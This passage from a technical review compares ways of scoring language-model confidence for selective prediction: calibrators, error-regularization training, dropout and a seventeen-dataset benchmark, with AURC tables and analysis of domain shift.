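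The calibrator gained in much the same way in the real experiment. Kamath and colleagues report that at 80% accuracy, SQuAD questions, which are half of the test set, account for 61.6% of the answers accepted with MaxProb and 67.6% of those accepted with the calibrator. Multiplying these shares by the coverage and the size of the test set gives roughly 2,380 SQuAD answers and 1,480 from the unknown domain for MaxProb, and roughly 3,030 and 1,450 for the calibrator. Nearly all the additional coverage consists of SQuAD questions that MaxProb rejected while accepting less reliable answers from the other domain.

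Part of the calibration mismatch between the domains comes from how answers are scored. SQuAD supplies one correct answer per question in training but accepts several in testing, so BERT is right more often on SQuAD than its probabilities suggest. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but remained overconfident on the other datasets.

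*Multicalibration* is stricter than calibration because it requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups as well as overall. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) illustrates the need for it with questions about US state capitals and requests for academic citations. A score can be right on average but too high for the citations and too low for the capitals.

### What a mixed test rewards

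A score on a mixed test reflects two abilities, ranking answers within a domain and recognising which domain is harder. In the invented example, the AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.59 with a single threshold and 0.75 with the domain-aware ordering. Both orderings have the same AUROC within each domain, 0.67 in A and 0.58 in B.

Pooling questions from different domains gives a confidence score credit for recognising hard domains, which some researchers regard as a flaw in the measurement. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tests confidence scores on four sets of questions about sound, images and video, on which accuracy ranges from roughly 40% to over 80%. Asking one model to state its own confidence gives an AUROC of 0.698 when the four sets are pooled, but only 0.656 when the AUROC is computed for each set and averaged. This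 method beats the paper's own trained score on the pooled figure but falls slightly behind it on the average. The paper therefore relies on the average.

The within-domain figures show whether a score can separate a model's good answers from its bad ones on a given subject. The pooled figure is the right one for someone who will apply one threshold to all incoming questions, because catching an unreliable answer helps equally whether the score detects a hard domain or a bad answer within it. Kamath and colleagues' result is pooled, so it is not evidence that the calibrator assesses individual questions better than MaxProb does.

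### Evidence from other groups and other models

The same fault appears when the groups are parts of a single dataset. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) thresholded MaxProb on five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. In MultiNLI (the MNLI of the first section), for example, models treat negation words as a sign that one sentence doesn't follow from the other. Cutting coverage on MultiNLI from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst, so abstention widened the gap between them. Dropout-based confidence gave similar results.

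On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the system abstained more, because the model was more often wrong on that group when it was more confident. This is worse than the invented example, in which higher confidence still goes with better answers inside each domain. Shifting one group's scores down would not help here. After a training method brought the groups to similar accuracy before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

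An operator who knows each question's domain can set a separate threshold for each domain and needs no calibrator to guess it. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They first used labelled answers to choose a single threshold meant to keep the error rate within a fixed limit. When the mix of groups in the test changed, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

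They then set thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty, falling back to a broader group when the narrower one could not justify an answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the models stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but their coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, one of those two models declined every question and the other exceeded the budget. Separate thresholds reduce coverage because each must be based on labelled answers from its own group, and a small group gives little assurance.

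Confidence can also be more informative in some domains than in others. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) asked 33 frontier language models to state their confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects, such as law and medicine, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. Shifting all of a subject's confidence scores up or down would correct for differences in accuracy between subjects, but it would not make confidence more informative within formal reasoning or natural science.

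### What the calibrator learns from

Kamath and colleagues removed the calibrator's features one at a time to see which mattered.

| Feature removed | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% |
| Top softmax probability | 18.61 | 55.5% |
| Second to fifth softmax probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% |
| Passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% |
| All five softmax probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% |

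Without any softmax probabilities, the calibrator does much worse than MaxProb, so it can improve on the model's own confidence but not replace it. Removing only the top probability barely hurts the calibrator, probably because the next four contain much of the same information.

Passage length is the most important single feature. Without it, the calibrator's advantage over MaxProb shrinks from 2.07 points to 0.75. Longer passages contain more phrases that could be mistaken for the answer, which is a reason to trust answers less in any domain. Length also partly identifies the domain. SQuAD passages average 137 tokens, while those in NewsQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA average about 600 to 800. A calibrator that has seen NewsQA can therefore learn to distrust answers from long passages, which carries over to TriviaQA and SearchQA.

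The calibrator beat MaxProb in every pairing and gained most when the known and unknown domains had similar passages. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped on the other, and training on NewsQA helped on both. Training on other datasets didn't help much on HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's questions, which require combining two paragraphs. Its passages are also closer to SQuAD's in length, which may give the calibrator less information to use.

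Other simple features did not help. When Kamath added question length, and then word overlap between question and passage, the AURC rose from 18.47 to 18.51 and 18.57. A long question may be easier in SQuAD, because it offers more words to match against the passage, and harder in HotpotQA, where it often joins two conditions. A feature that is linked to easier questions in one domain and harder questions in another can mislead a calibrator in a third.

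A good confidence score needs information about both the question's domain and the model's confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained a detector with the calibrator's features, data and type of model to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used its output as confidence. Its AURC was 24.23 and its coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, both worse than MaxProb. In the invented example, a detector that ranks domain A first would match the domain-aware selector's 87.5% accuracy at half coverage. At a quarter coverage it would stay at 87.5%, because it could not separate A's better answers from its worse ones, while the domain-aware selector, which also uses confidence, would reach 95%.

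Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave a calibrator a richer input, the average of the question-answering model's final-layer activations over the question and passage. When they plotted these averages for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line could almost separate the two datasets, but right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. So the activations of such a model encode the domain more clearly than whether the answer is right.

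They also retested the earlier calibrator's features, including the dropout ones, with a different learning algorithm and on a mixture of four datasets that the calibrator had not seen. When trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA, the calibrator reached 39.7% coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for MaxProb. When trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions, it reached 51.5%, compared with 45.9% for MaxProb, on a slightly different test mixture. Adding the activations raised the calibrator's coverage to 41.6% and 54.3%. The calibrator beat MaxProb in both settings, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the choice of known domain.

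### Where the advantage disappears

Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions from none to all, in both the calibrator's training data and the test set. The calibrator's lead over MaxProb was largest when the test mixed SQuAD with the unfamiliar dataset, and close to zero when every question came from one or the other. This is what the two-domain example predicts, and it means overconfidence in a new domain does not by itself make MaxProb a poor way to rank answers there.

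Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, reached a similar result with RoBERTa, a later BERT-style model. They trained calibrators on 500 labelled questions from the test domain and measured the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, across all coverage levels, so higher is better. The calibrator with the earlier seven features scored 76.6 on TriviaQA alone, against 76.7 for MaxProb, and 76.8 on HotpotQA alone, against 75.7. With only 100 labelled questions, it fell below MaxProb on both, scoring 74.8 on TriviaQA and 75.2 on HotpotQA.

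They then mixed SQuAD questions into the tests, and the same calibrator beat MaxProb in all six pairings of different known and unknown domains, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The gains were smaller when the unknown domain was an adversarial version of SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage: 0.6 points after training on TriviaQA and 1.1 after HotpotQA. These passages barely differ in length from the originals, so the calibrator can no longer rely on its best clue to the domain.

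Ye and Durrett got larger gains over MaxProb on the adversarial questions, 5.9 and 6.7 points, with features that measure how much the model's answer depended on different kinds of words, such as proper names in the question. These features share dropout's main drawback, because the system has to run the model many times on each question, in this case with some words masked.

The calibrator also loses its lead when the developer has labelled questions from the test domain. Kamath and colleagues gave both methods 2,000 of them. MaxProb on a retrained BERT had an AURC of 16.35, against 17.87 for the calibrator on the original model. Retraining helps because it improves the answers themselves. On average, BERT's accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset rose from 39% to 53%, and on SearchQA from 18% to 60%. A calibrator can only withhold answers, and few of the original model's answers on SearchQA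 were right.

Ye and Durrett found the same with 500 questions, except on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, retraining RoBERTa and using MaxProb scored 82.5, and their best calibrator scored 78.2. On TriviaQA, where retraining raised exact-match accuracy only from 53.2% to 56.2%, the calibrator scored 78.7 and retraining scored 77.6. The calibrator beat retraining there only with the features that take more compute, since it scored 76.6 with the seven that take little.

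Exact-match marking accounts for some of the remaining gap between the calibrator and a perfect ranking. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the calibrator's most overconfident mistakes on TriviaQA, after training it with NewsQA as the known domain. In 62% of them, BERT had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly longer or shorter version of the accepted one. On HotpotQA the figure was 34%. They also read HotpotQA cases in which the system abstained although its answer was right. In 65% of these, the passage contained only one plausible answer, such as a single length for a question about length. BERT may have guessed these answers from the type of phrase without following the required reasoning, so low confidence was reasonable.

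## Error regularization and dropout tested within one domain

A calibrator learns from the main model's mistakes without changing the model. Another option is to train the main model so that its softmax probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training penalty to do this, called error regularization. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tested the penalty or test-time dropout, mostly on sentence classification and on test data that resembled the training data. They disagreed about whether dropout helps.

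### A penalty for confident mistakes

Ordinary training scores each example separately. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right label, so it pushes that probability up regardless of what happens on other examples. Selective prediction depends on comparisons between examples. Xin and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss that compares examples in pairs:

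total loss = Σ H(i) + λ × Σ max(0, c(i) − c(j))²

The first sum runs over all examples, and H(i) is the cross-entropy on example i. The second sum is the penalty, weighted by λ. It runs only over pairs in which the model's error on i is larger than its error on j, and c is the top softmax probability. A pair adds to the penalty only if the model is more confident about i than about j. It then adds the square of the difference in confidence, so large reversals are penalized much more than small ones.

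Suppose a batch of five two-class examples contains four right answers with confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.80. The wrong answer has higher confidence than the last two right ones, and the squared gaps sum to 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05. With λ at 0.05, the value that Xin and colleagues chose for BERT-base, error regularization adds 0.0025 to the loss, compared with about 2.63 from cross-entropy. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering confidence in the wrong answer or raising it in those two right ones.

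Xin and colleagues measure the error on an example in two ways. The current error is 1 if the model gets the example wrong at that point in training and 0 if it gets it right. The history error is the average of these values since training began. An example the model got wrong at seven of the first ten checks has a history error of 0.7, so it counts as harder than one the model always got right, even if the model now gets both right.

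MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples form about 77 billion pairs, far too many to compare, so the method compares only examples in the same minibatch, the 32 examples that the model processes together before each update. With the current error, it pairs every wrong answer in the batch with every right one. With the history error, it sorts the batch by error and pairs the top 20% with the other 80%, because the model gets roughly 20% of training examples wrong at any time in the current-error version. The history version also has to check the whole training set ten times per epoch (one pass through the training data) to keep the history up to date, while the current-error version needs no such checks.

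### What the penalty gained

Xin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and ALBERT, a BERT variant that shares parameters across layers. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model already trained on large amounts of general text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, from scratch. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. These results are for BERT-base and use MaxProb as the confidence score throughout.

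| Test set | AURC, no penalty | AURC, current error | AURC, history error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 33.8 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| QNLI | 111.9 | 100.1 | 113.9 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 514.8 | 479.1 | 490.7 |

The figures appear to be sums of the risk over all thresholds instead of averages, so they grow with the size of the test set. If so, 514.8 on MNLI's 9,800 test examples is an AURC of about 5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the improvement comes from ranking the examples better by confidence.

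Xin and colleagues report that the penalty lowered scores by about 10% on average, but that average uses whichever version did better in each case, which a developer could not know in advance. Across all four models and all the test sets, the current-error version lowered AURC by 8.5% on average and the history-error version by 5.9%. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between training runs.

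MNLI has a second test set from genres missing from its training data. The domain shift is mild, since BERT-base was 84.9% accurate on the familiar genres and 84.6% on the unfamiliar ones. Across the four models, error regularization using the current error lowered AURC by an average of 6.3% on familiar genres and 2.8% on unfamiliar ones. Using the history error lowered it by about 6% on both.

They also tested a different kind of shift by removing one label from the training data. In MNLI, a pair of sentences is neutral when the first neither supports nor contradicts the second. For a test called bMNLI, they deleted the neutral pairs from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they make up about a third of the examples. They made bSST-5 the same way from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences rated on five levels, after merging strong and mild ratings. About a fifth of the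 bSST-5 test examples are neutral. The model has no neutral label to choose, so it gets every neutral example wrong, and a good confidence score should rank those examples low.

On the familiar genres of bMNLI, the current-error penalty lowered AURC from 1,645 to 1,562 for BERT-base, from 1,861 to 1,477 for BERT-large and from 1,579 to 1,564 for ALBERT. Xin and colleagues also calculated a model's accuracy if it called every low-confidence example neutral. Even with the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, this raised BERT-base's accuracy only from 63.9% to 70.6%, or to 71.1% with the penalty. Recognising every neutral pair without losing any other right answer would have added about 33 points, so most neutral pairs still got high confidence or could not be told apart from pairs that the model judged correctly.

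These tests change the labels but not the sources of the text. Like the newsgroup test of Ovadia and colleagues, they are closer to outlier detection than to abstention in a new domain.

### Refinement, or AUROC under another name

Xin and colleagues designed the penalty to reduce reversed pairs, in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. They report reversed pairs as a share of n², where n is the number of test examples. Gu and Hopkins point out that this share depends on accuracy as well as on how confidence orders the answers. In their example, two models each answer ten questions and have seven reversed pairs, so both score 7/100. One model gets six answers right and four wrong, so seven of its 24 possible pairs are reversed. The other gets nine right and one wrong, so seven of its nine possible pairs are reversed, which is worse than random.

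Their measure, refinement, divides by the number of pairs that could be reversed:

refinement = 1 − reversed pairs / (right answers × wrong answers)

The two models score 1 − 7/24 = 0.71 and 1 − 7/9 = 0.22. If no right answer ties with a wrong one, every pair that is not reversed is in the right order, so refinement equals AUROC. A tied pair counts as half a success in AUROC and a full success in refinement. A model that gives every answer the same confidence therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 but a refinement of 1. Ties are rare with softmax probabilities but common with coarse scores, such as the number of dropout runs that agree on an answer.

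The same formula converts the reversed-pair shares in *The Art of Abstention* into AUROCs. The current-error penalty raised BERT-base's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 on the familiar MNLI genres and from 0.849 to 0.855 on QNLI. Replacing the LSTM with BERT-base raised AUROC on QNLI much more, from 0.62 to 0.85.

### Repeating the comparison with more training runs

Gu and Hopkins compared selective prediction methods on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They used MRPC, QNLI, MNLI, CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), SST-2 (is a film-review sentence positive or negative?) and RTE, a smaller relative of MNLI. They fine-tuned BERT-base on half of each training set and used the other half to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For the final comparison, they trained ten models per task with different random seeds, giving 60 trials to compare each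 method with MaxProb.

Every method's results varied considerably from seed to seed, but dropout was the clearest improvement. With 30 runs per question, both the mean and the variance form had higher refinement than MaxProb in 62% to 85% of trials (95% confidence interval). These percentages don't measure how large the differences were. The trials also cover only six tasks, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about a new task.

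Error regularization was not reliably better than MaxProb at batch sizes of 8 and 16. Results improved from 8 to 16, and Gu and Hopkins suggest that the penalty needs batches of at least 32, which did not fit in their computer's memory. Xin and colleagues had used 32. Batch size limits how many pairs of wrong and right answers the penalty can compare. If 20% of training answers are wrong, a batch of 8 contains about 9 such pairs, a batch of 16 about 38, and a batch of 32 about 159. Four batches of 8 contain as many examples as one batch of 32, but only about 36 pairs.

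Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) had also tested the penalty and dropout, in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*. They trained six models per setting, using ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT. They used three GLUE tasks and CoNLL-2003, where the model must find names of people, places and organisations in a text. The table gives the average AURC for ELECTRA. An answer on CoNLL-2003 counts as right only if the model labels the whole sentence correctly.

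| Confidence score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 18.8 |
| MaxProb after error regularization | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 | 21.3 |
| Dropout mean | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| Dropout variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 16.1 |
| Distance from training classes | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 17.3 |

Error regularization helped on MRPC and SST-2 but hurt on CoLA and CoNLL-2003. The pattern was the same with DeBERTa, whose results suggest that batch size does not fully explain it. The penalty lowered AURC on SST-2 from 17.8 to 16.5 with batches of 4, and raised it on CoLA from 64.1 to 71.3 with batches of 16.

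Some of the gain on MRPC may have a cause other than the penalty. Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned the training settings for accuracy separately for each version of the model, and ELECTRA trained for 7 epochs with the penalty but 12 without it. The result without the penalty also varied widely across the six seeds, with a mean of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 8.1. MRPC's test set has only about 400 examples, so a difference of a few points between two single training runs, like the one Xin and colleagues report for BERT-base, could easily be chance.

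The method in the last row of the table needs only one run of the model. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from the nearest class of training examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues also constrain the weights of one of the last layers so that these distances stay meaningful. This score matched or beat dropout on the three GLUE tasks. Gu and Hopkins tried a different distance-based score, TrustScore, which appeared to be the weakest method they tested.

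Vazhentsev and colleagues suppose that a person labels the 20% of MRPC examples with the lowest confidence, always correctly. With dropout on an error-regularized model, the combined accuracy of person and model rises from 88.4% to 96.0%. This is about 1.3 points higher than with plain MaxProb, or about five more correct answers on 400 examples.

### Why the dropout results conflict

Xin and colleagues found dropout variance worse than MaxProb in nearly every test, while Gu and Hopkins found it better in most trials. Two further studies help explain the disagreement. *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues, 2021) tests where in the network to apply dropout, and *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) examines whether dropout is worth the extra computation. The table compares the designs of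 all six studies.

| Study | Active dropout | Rate | Runs | Trained models per result | Variance against MaxProb | Mean against MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Whole model | 0.01 | 10 | Single figure | Worse | Not tested |
| Kamath and colleagues | Whole model | As in training | 30 | 1 | Much worse | Better |
| Gu and Hopkins | Whole model | As in training | 30 | 10 | Better | Better |
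| Shelmanov and colleagues | Whole model | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | Better | Better |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | Last layer | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Whole model | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | Better | Better |
| Holm and colleagues | Last layer | 0.5 | 50 | Single figure | Not tested | Similar or worse |

Shelmanov and colleagues found that dropout improved on MaxProb when applied throughout ELECTRA, but not when applied only in the last layer. On three GLUE tasks, MaxProb had an AUROC of about 79%. Dropout throughout the model raised it by 2.9 to 7.2 points with the variance and by 3.2 to 5.5 points with the mean. Last-layer dropout lowered it by 1.4 to 3.0 points with the variance and by up to half a point with the mean. Last-layer dropout is faster because the system runs most of the network only once. On the SST-2 test data, it took 3.2 seconds, compared with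 3.1 for a single ordinary run and 65.5 for 20 runs of the whole model.

Which statistic works may also depend on the number of possible answers. If the top answer has probability p, a small random shift of size s in its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), moves p by about s × p(1 − p). Suppose dropout causes shifts of the same size s for every answer. An answer at 0.9 then moves by about 0.09s and one at 0.6 by about 0.24s, so the variance form gives the first higher confidence, as MaxProb does. In a two-class task the top probability is at least 0.5, so the two scores always rank answers in the same order. A question-answering model chooses among hundreds of phrases, and its top answer may have a probability of only 0.1. That answer also moves by about 0.09s, so the variance form gives it the same confidence as the answer at 0.9.

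This could explain why the variance did so badly when Kamath and colleagues tested it on question answering but did well for Gu and Hopkins, whose tasks all have two classes except MNLI, which has three. The mean form avoids the problem because it keeps the size of the probability. None of the six studies tests this explanation directly.

The number of runs matters more for the variance than for the mean. If the probabilities from separate runs are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true variance with 10 runs and about 26% with 30. Xin and colleagues found that the variance form needed at least 20 runs to match MaxProb, but their main results used 10. For the LSTM on QNLI, the variance form's AUROC works out to about 0.50, no better than chance.

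These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results. Xin and colleagues also tried BERT-base with a dropout rate of 0.1 and up to 100 runs, and the variance form did worse than at a rate of 0.01. Gu and Hopkins used BERT-base with dropout at its training rate and found that the variance form usually helped. One possible reason is that Gu and Hopkins trained for up to six epochs, compared with three for Xin and colleagues, and longer fine-tuning tends to make softmax probabilities more extreme. Chance is another possible reason, because Xin and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The results from ten seeds per task deserve more weight, though they come from only one model.

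### Cost, noise and new domains

Holm and colleagues tested last-layer dropout on five text-classification datasets, using a small network that takes either BERT's output or older word vectors as input. They removed the least certain examples and measured performance on the rest. Most differences between the methods were small. With BERT's output, removing 20% of the posts in a 20-way newsgroup classification raised the F1 score to 0.945 with softmax, 0.923 with the dropout mean, and 0.939 with a score that measures how evenly the 50 dropout runs split their votes among the classes. Even with most of the network running only once, the dropout passes took between 12 and about 270 times as long as a single softmax pass, depending on the dataset.

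When Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT representations of the newsgroup posts, softmax became highly overconfident and dropout much less so. They measured calibration, so the experiment does not establish that dropout was any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Random noise in a network's internal representations is also quite unlike text about a new subject.

Gu and Hopkins excluded domain shift from their study, so they tested MNLI only on the genres seen in training. Xin and colleagues did not set out to study domain shift either, but their unfamiliar MNLI genres and missing labels are the closest these experiments come to testing the error regularization penalty under shift. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) later applied the same penalty to predicting the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. Kamath and colleagues tested dropout directly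 on unfamiliar data in mixed-domain experiments, as did Varshney and colleagues in a comparison on 17 datasets, but these studies include no equivalent test of error regularization on questions from a new domain.

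## A seventeen-dataset comparison finds no consistent winner

Varshney and colleagues tested dropout, label smoothing and three kinds of calibrator on 17 datasets and concluded that no method "consistently and considerably outperforms MaxProb" across in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial data. That conclusion is fair for the three settings together, but on out-of-domain data alone the trained methods did better than the paper's text suggests. A simple calibrator had a lower AURC than MaxProb for all six training sets, although the gain was less than one point for four of them.

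### The design

Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on six datasets from three tasks. Three datasets cover inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), two cover duplicate detection (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing), and the sixth is SQuAD.

| Training data | Task | Out-of-domain tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Inference | MNLI, DNLI | HANS, Breaking NLI, NLI-Diagnostics, Stress Test |
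| MNLI | Inference | SNLI, DNLI | The same four |
| DNLI | Inference | Presumably SNLI, MNLI | The same four |
| QQP | Duplicate detection | Presumably MRPC | PAWS-QQP, PAWS-Wiki |
| MRPC | Duplicate detection | QQP | The same two |
| SQuAD | Question answering | NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions | Not named |

The comparison used dropout with 10 or 30 passes per input. For label smoothing, it used the retrained model's MaxProb as confidence. The question-answering tests left out label smoothing because the researchers regard it as a classification method.

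Two of the calibrators, a classifier and a regressor, are random forests trained on a few simple features. On SQuAD, they use the same seven features as Kamath and colleagues. On the other tasks, they use the lengths of the two sentences, the probability of each label and the label the model chose. The classifier learns to predict whether the main model's answer is right. The regressor learns to predict 0.5 + MaxProb/2 for a right answer and 0.5 − MaxProb/2 for a wrong one. For example, if MaxProb is 0.9, the target is 0.95 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one.

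The text calibrator is a second BERT-base model. It uses the input text, without any of these features, to predict whether the main model answered correctly. All three calibrators were trained only on held-out examples from the main model's training dataset, with no out-of-domain data before the test.

### Familiar data

The tables below give AURC in percent, with 30 runs for dropout.

| Training data | MaxProb | Dropout | Label smoothing | Classifier | Regressor | Text calibrator |
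|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 7.02 |
| MNLI | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 13.51 |
| DNLI | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 | 3.90 | 5.46 |
| QQP | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| MRPC | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 | 6.52 | 13.35 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.00 | n/a | 6.15 | 6.25 | 14.72 |

Dropout beat MaxProb on all six datasets, but never by more than 0.8 points. The only large gains came on DNLI, a set of sentence pairs from dialogue, where the classifier nearly halved the AURC. Varshney and colleagues trace this to differences in accuracy between predicted labels. On DNLI, the model was right 94% of the time when it answered "entailment", 91% when it answered "contradiction" and 76% when it answered "neutral". A calibrator given the predicted label can rank neutral answers lower. The gain on a mixed test set has the same source, except that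 accuracy there differs by domain instead of by label.

### Unfamiliar data

| Training data | MaxProb | Dropout | Label smoothing | Classifier | Regressor | Text calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 | 23.12 | 34.74 |
| MNLI | 16.48 | 16.18 | 16.94 | 14.16 | 14.84 | 26.12 |
| DNLI | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 | 53.08 | 53.58 |
| QQP | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 | 28.53 | 38.25 |
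| MRPC | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.05 | 39.82 | 39.99 | 39.75 |
| SQuAD | 46.73 | 44.35 | n/a | 45.93 | 45.94 | 60.31 |

Varshney and colleagues describe the out-of-domain improvement as negligible, at 0.08 against 0.28 in-domain. The in-domain figure matches the average gain from dropout with 10 runs on the three inference datasets. That setting lost 0.20 points out-of-domain. The closest match for the out-of-domain figure is dropout with 30 runs on the same datasets, but the table shows an average loss of 0.08 there, alongside an in-domain gain of 0.51. The preprint and the published version contain the same figures.

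Inference was dropout's weakest task, so those averages understate the methods' results on other tasks. The classifier and the regressor both beat MaxProb for all six training sets, by 1.1 points on average. If the six comparisons were independent coin tosses, six wins would happen about once in 64 tries, but they share some test data. The classifier's best result came after MNLI training, where it lowered the AURC from 16.48 to 14.16. On DNLI, its in-domain gain of 3.48 points shrank to 1.24 out of domain, perhaps because the link between label and accuracy is weaker on other datasets.

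The largest gain in the table came from dropout after training on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. Dropout lowered AURC from 31.72 to 23.61, or by about a quarter. The test data were presumably MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs, so this result probably comes from a single small dataset. When the model was trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, dropout lowered AURC by only 2.25 points.

Each cell gives a single figure with no measure of spread, and AURC can change by several points between training runs. This matters most for label smoothing, which requires training a new model. A calibrator reorders an existing model's answers, so its small gains are less likely to be due to chance differences between training runs.

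The averages also hide large differences between test sets. In a companion paper, the same SNLI-trained model has a MaxProb AURC of 14.22 on MNLI. Since its average over MNLI and DNLI is 23.34, its AURC on DNLI must be above 30.

### Adversarial data

| Training data | MaxProb | Dropout | Label smoothing | Classifier | Regressor | Text calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 32.40 | 32.47 | 31.70 | 33.00 | 33.95 | 40.68 |
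| MNLI | 28.39 | 29.18 | 28.55 | 29.57 | 29.67 | 35.79 |
| DNLI | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 | 52.83 | 58.13 |
| QQP | 60.90 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 60.25 |
| MRPC | 63.88 | 65.62 | 64.99 | 64.99 | 65.13 | 64.22 |
| SQuAD | 33.69 | 33.05 | n/a | 33.27 | 33.18 | 47.87 |

On adversarial data, MaxProb usually won. The other methods beat it in only 6 of 29 comparisons, compared with 19 in-domain and 22 out-of-domain. In the preprint, Varshney and colleagues wrote that all the methods failed to match MaxProb on adversarial data. The published version changes "all" to "most" in the introduction but keeps "all" in the results section. "Most" is correct, because dropout, the classifier and the regressor each beat MaxProb by 0.4 to 0.6 points on SQuAD. It is unclear what those SQuAD figures measure, because the 17 datasets do not include an adversarial question-answering set.

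The two PAWS datasets contain sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Is there a train from Leeds to York?" and "Is there a train from York to Leeds?" A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of duplication will be confidently wrong about many of them. Ranking answers at random gives an AURC equal to the error rate on average. MaxProb's AURC after QQP training is 60.9, so either the model gets at least 60.9% of these pairs wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin, or its confidence ranks its answers worse than a random order would.

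Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's weaker results to the poor accuracy of the individual runs, which makes their combination even worse. If every run relies on the same shortcut, averaging them still ranks the same confident wrong answers highest.

### Why the text calibrator failed

The text calibrator had the most information about each input and did worst. After SQuAD training, it raised the AURC from 6.71 to 14.72 on familiar questions and from 46.73 to 60.31 on unfamiliar ones.

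The second figure is about what a random order would give. Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD-trained BERT got an average of 61.1% of answers wrong on the same five unfamiliar datasets, so if the two models were about equally accurate, a random order would have an AURC of about 61. The AURC of 14.72 on SQuAD itself is better than random, since the earlier model got 19% wrong there. The text calibrator therefore learned something about familiar questions that did not carry over to new ones.

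Varshney and colleagues suggest that correctness is hard to learn from text because the model represents the questions it gets right and wrong in nearly the same way. Zhang, Gong and Choi had seen the same similarity when they plotted BERT-style activations. The text calibrator also doesn't use the main model's probabilities, and a random forest without them did much worse than MaxProb in earlier tests by Kamath and colleagues. The calibrator probably also had too few errors to learn from, since a BERT model gets only about one SNLI pair in ten wrong.

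DNLI was the only familiar dataset where the text calibrator beat MaxProb (5.46 against 7.36). Accuracy on DNLI depends heavily on the label, and a model that reads both sentences can often work out which label fits.

### When most answers are wrong

Most of the out-of-domain and adversarial AURCs are above 30, and there is a limit to how much better ranking can lower them. When most answers are wrong, the correct ones run out at low coverage even with a perfect confidence score. The table uses Geifman and colleagues' formula to show the best possible AURC at a range of error rates.

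| Share of answers wrong | AURC of a random order | AURC of a perfect order | Highest possible coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0 | 2.1 | 100% |
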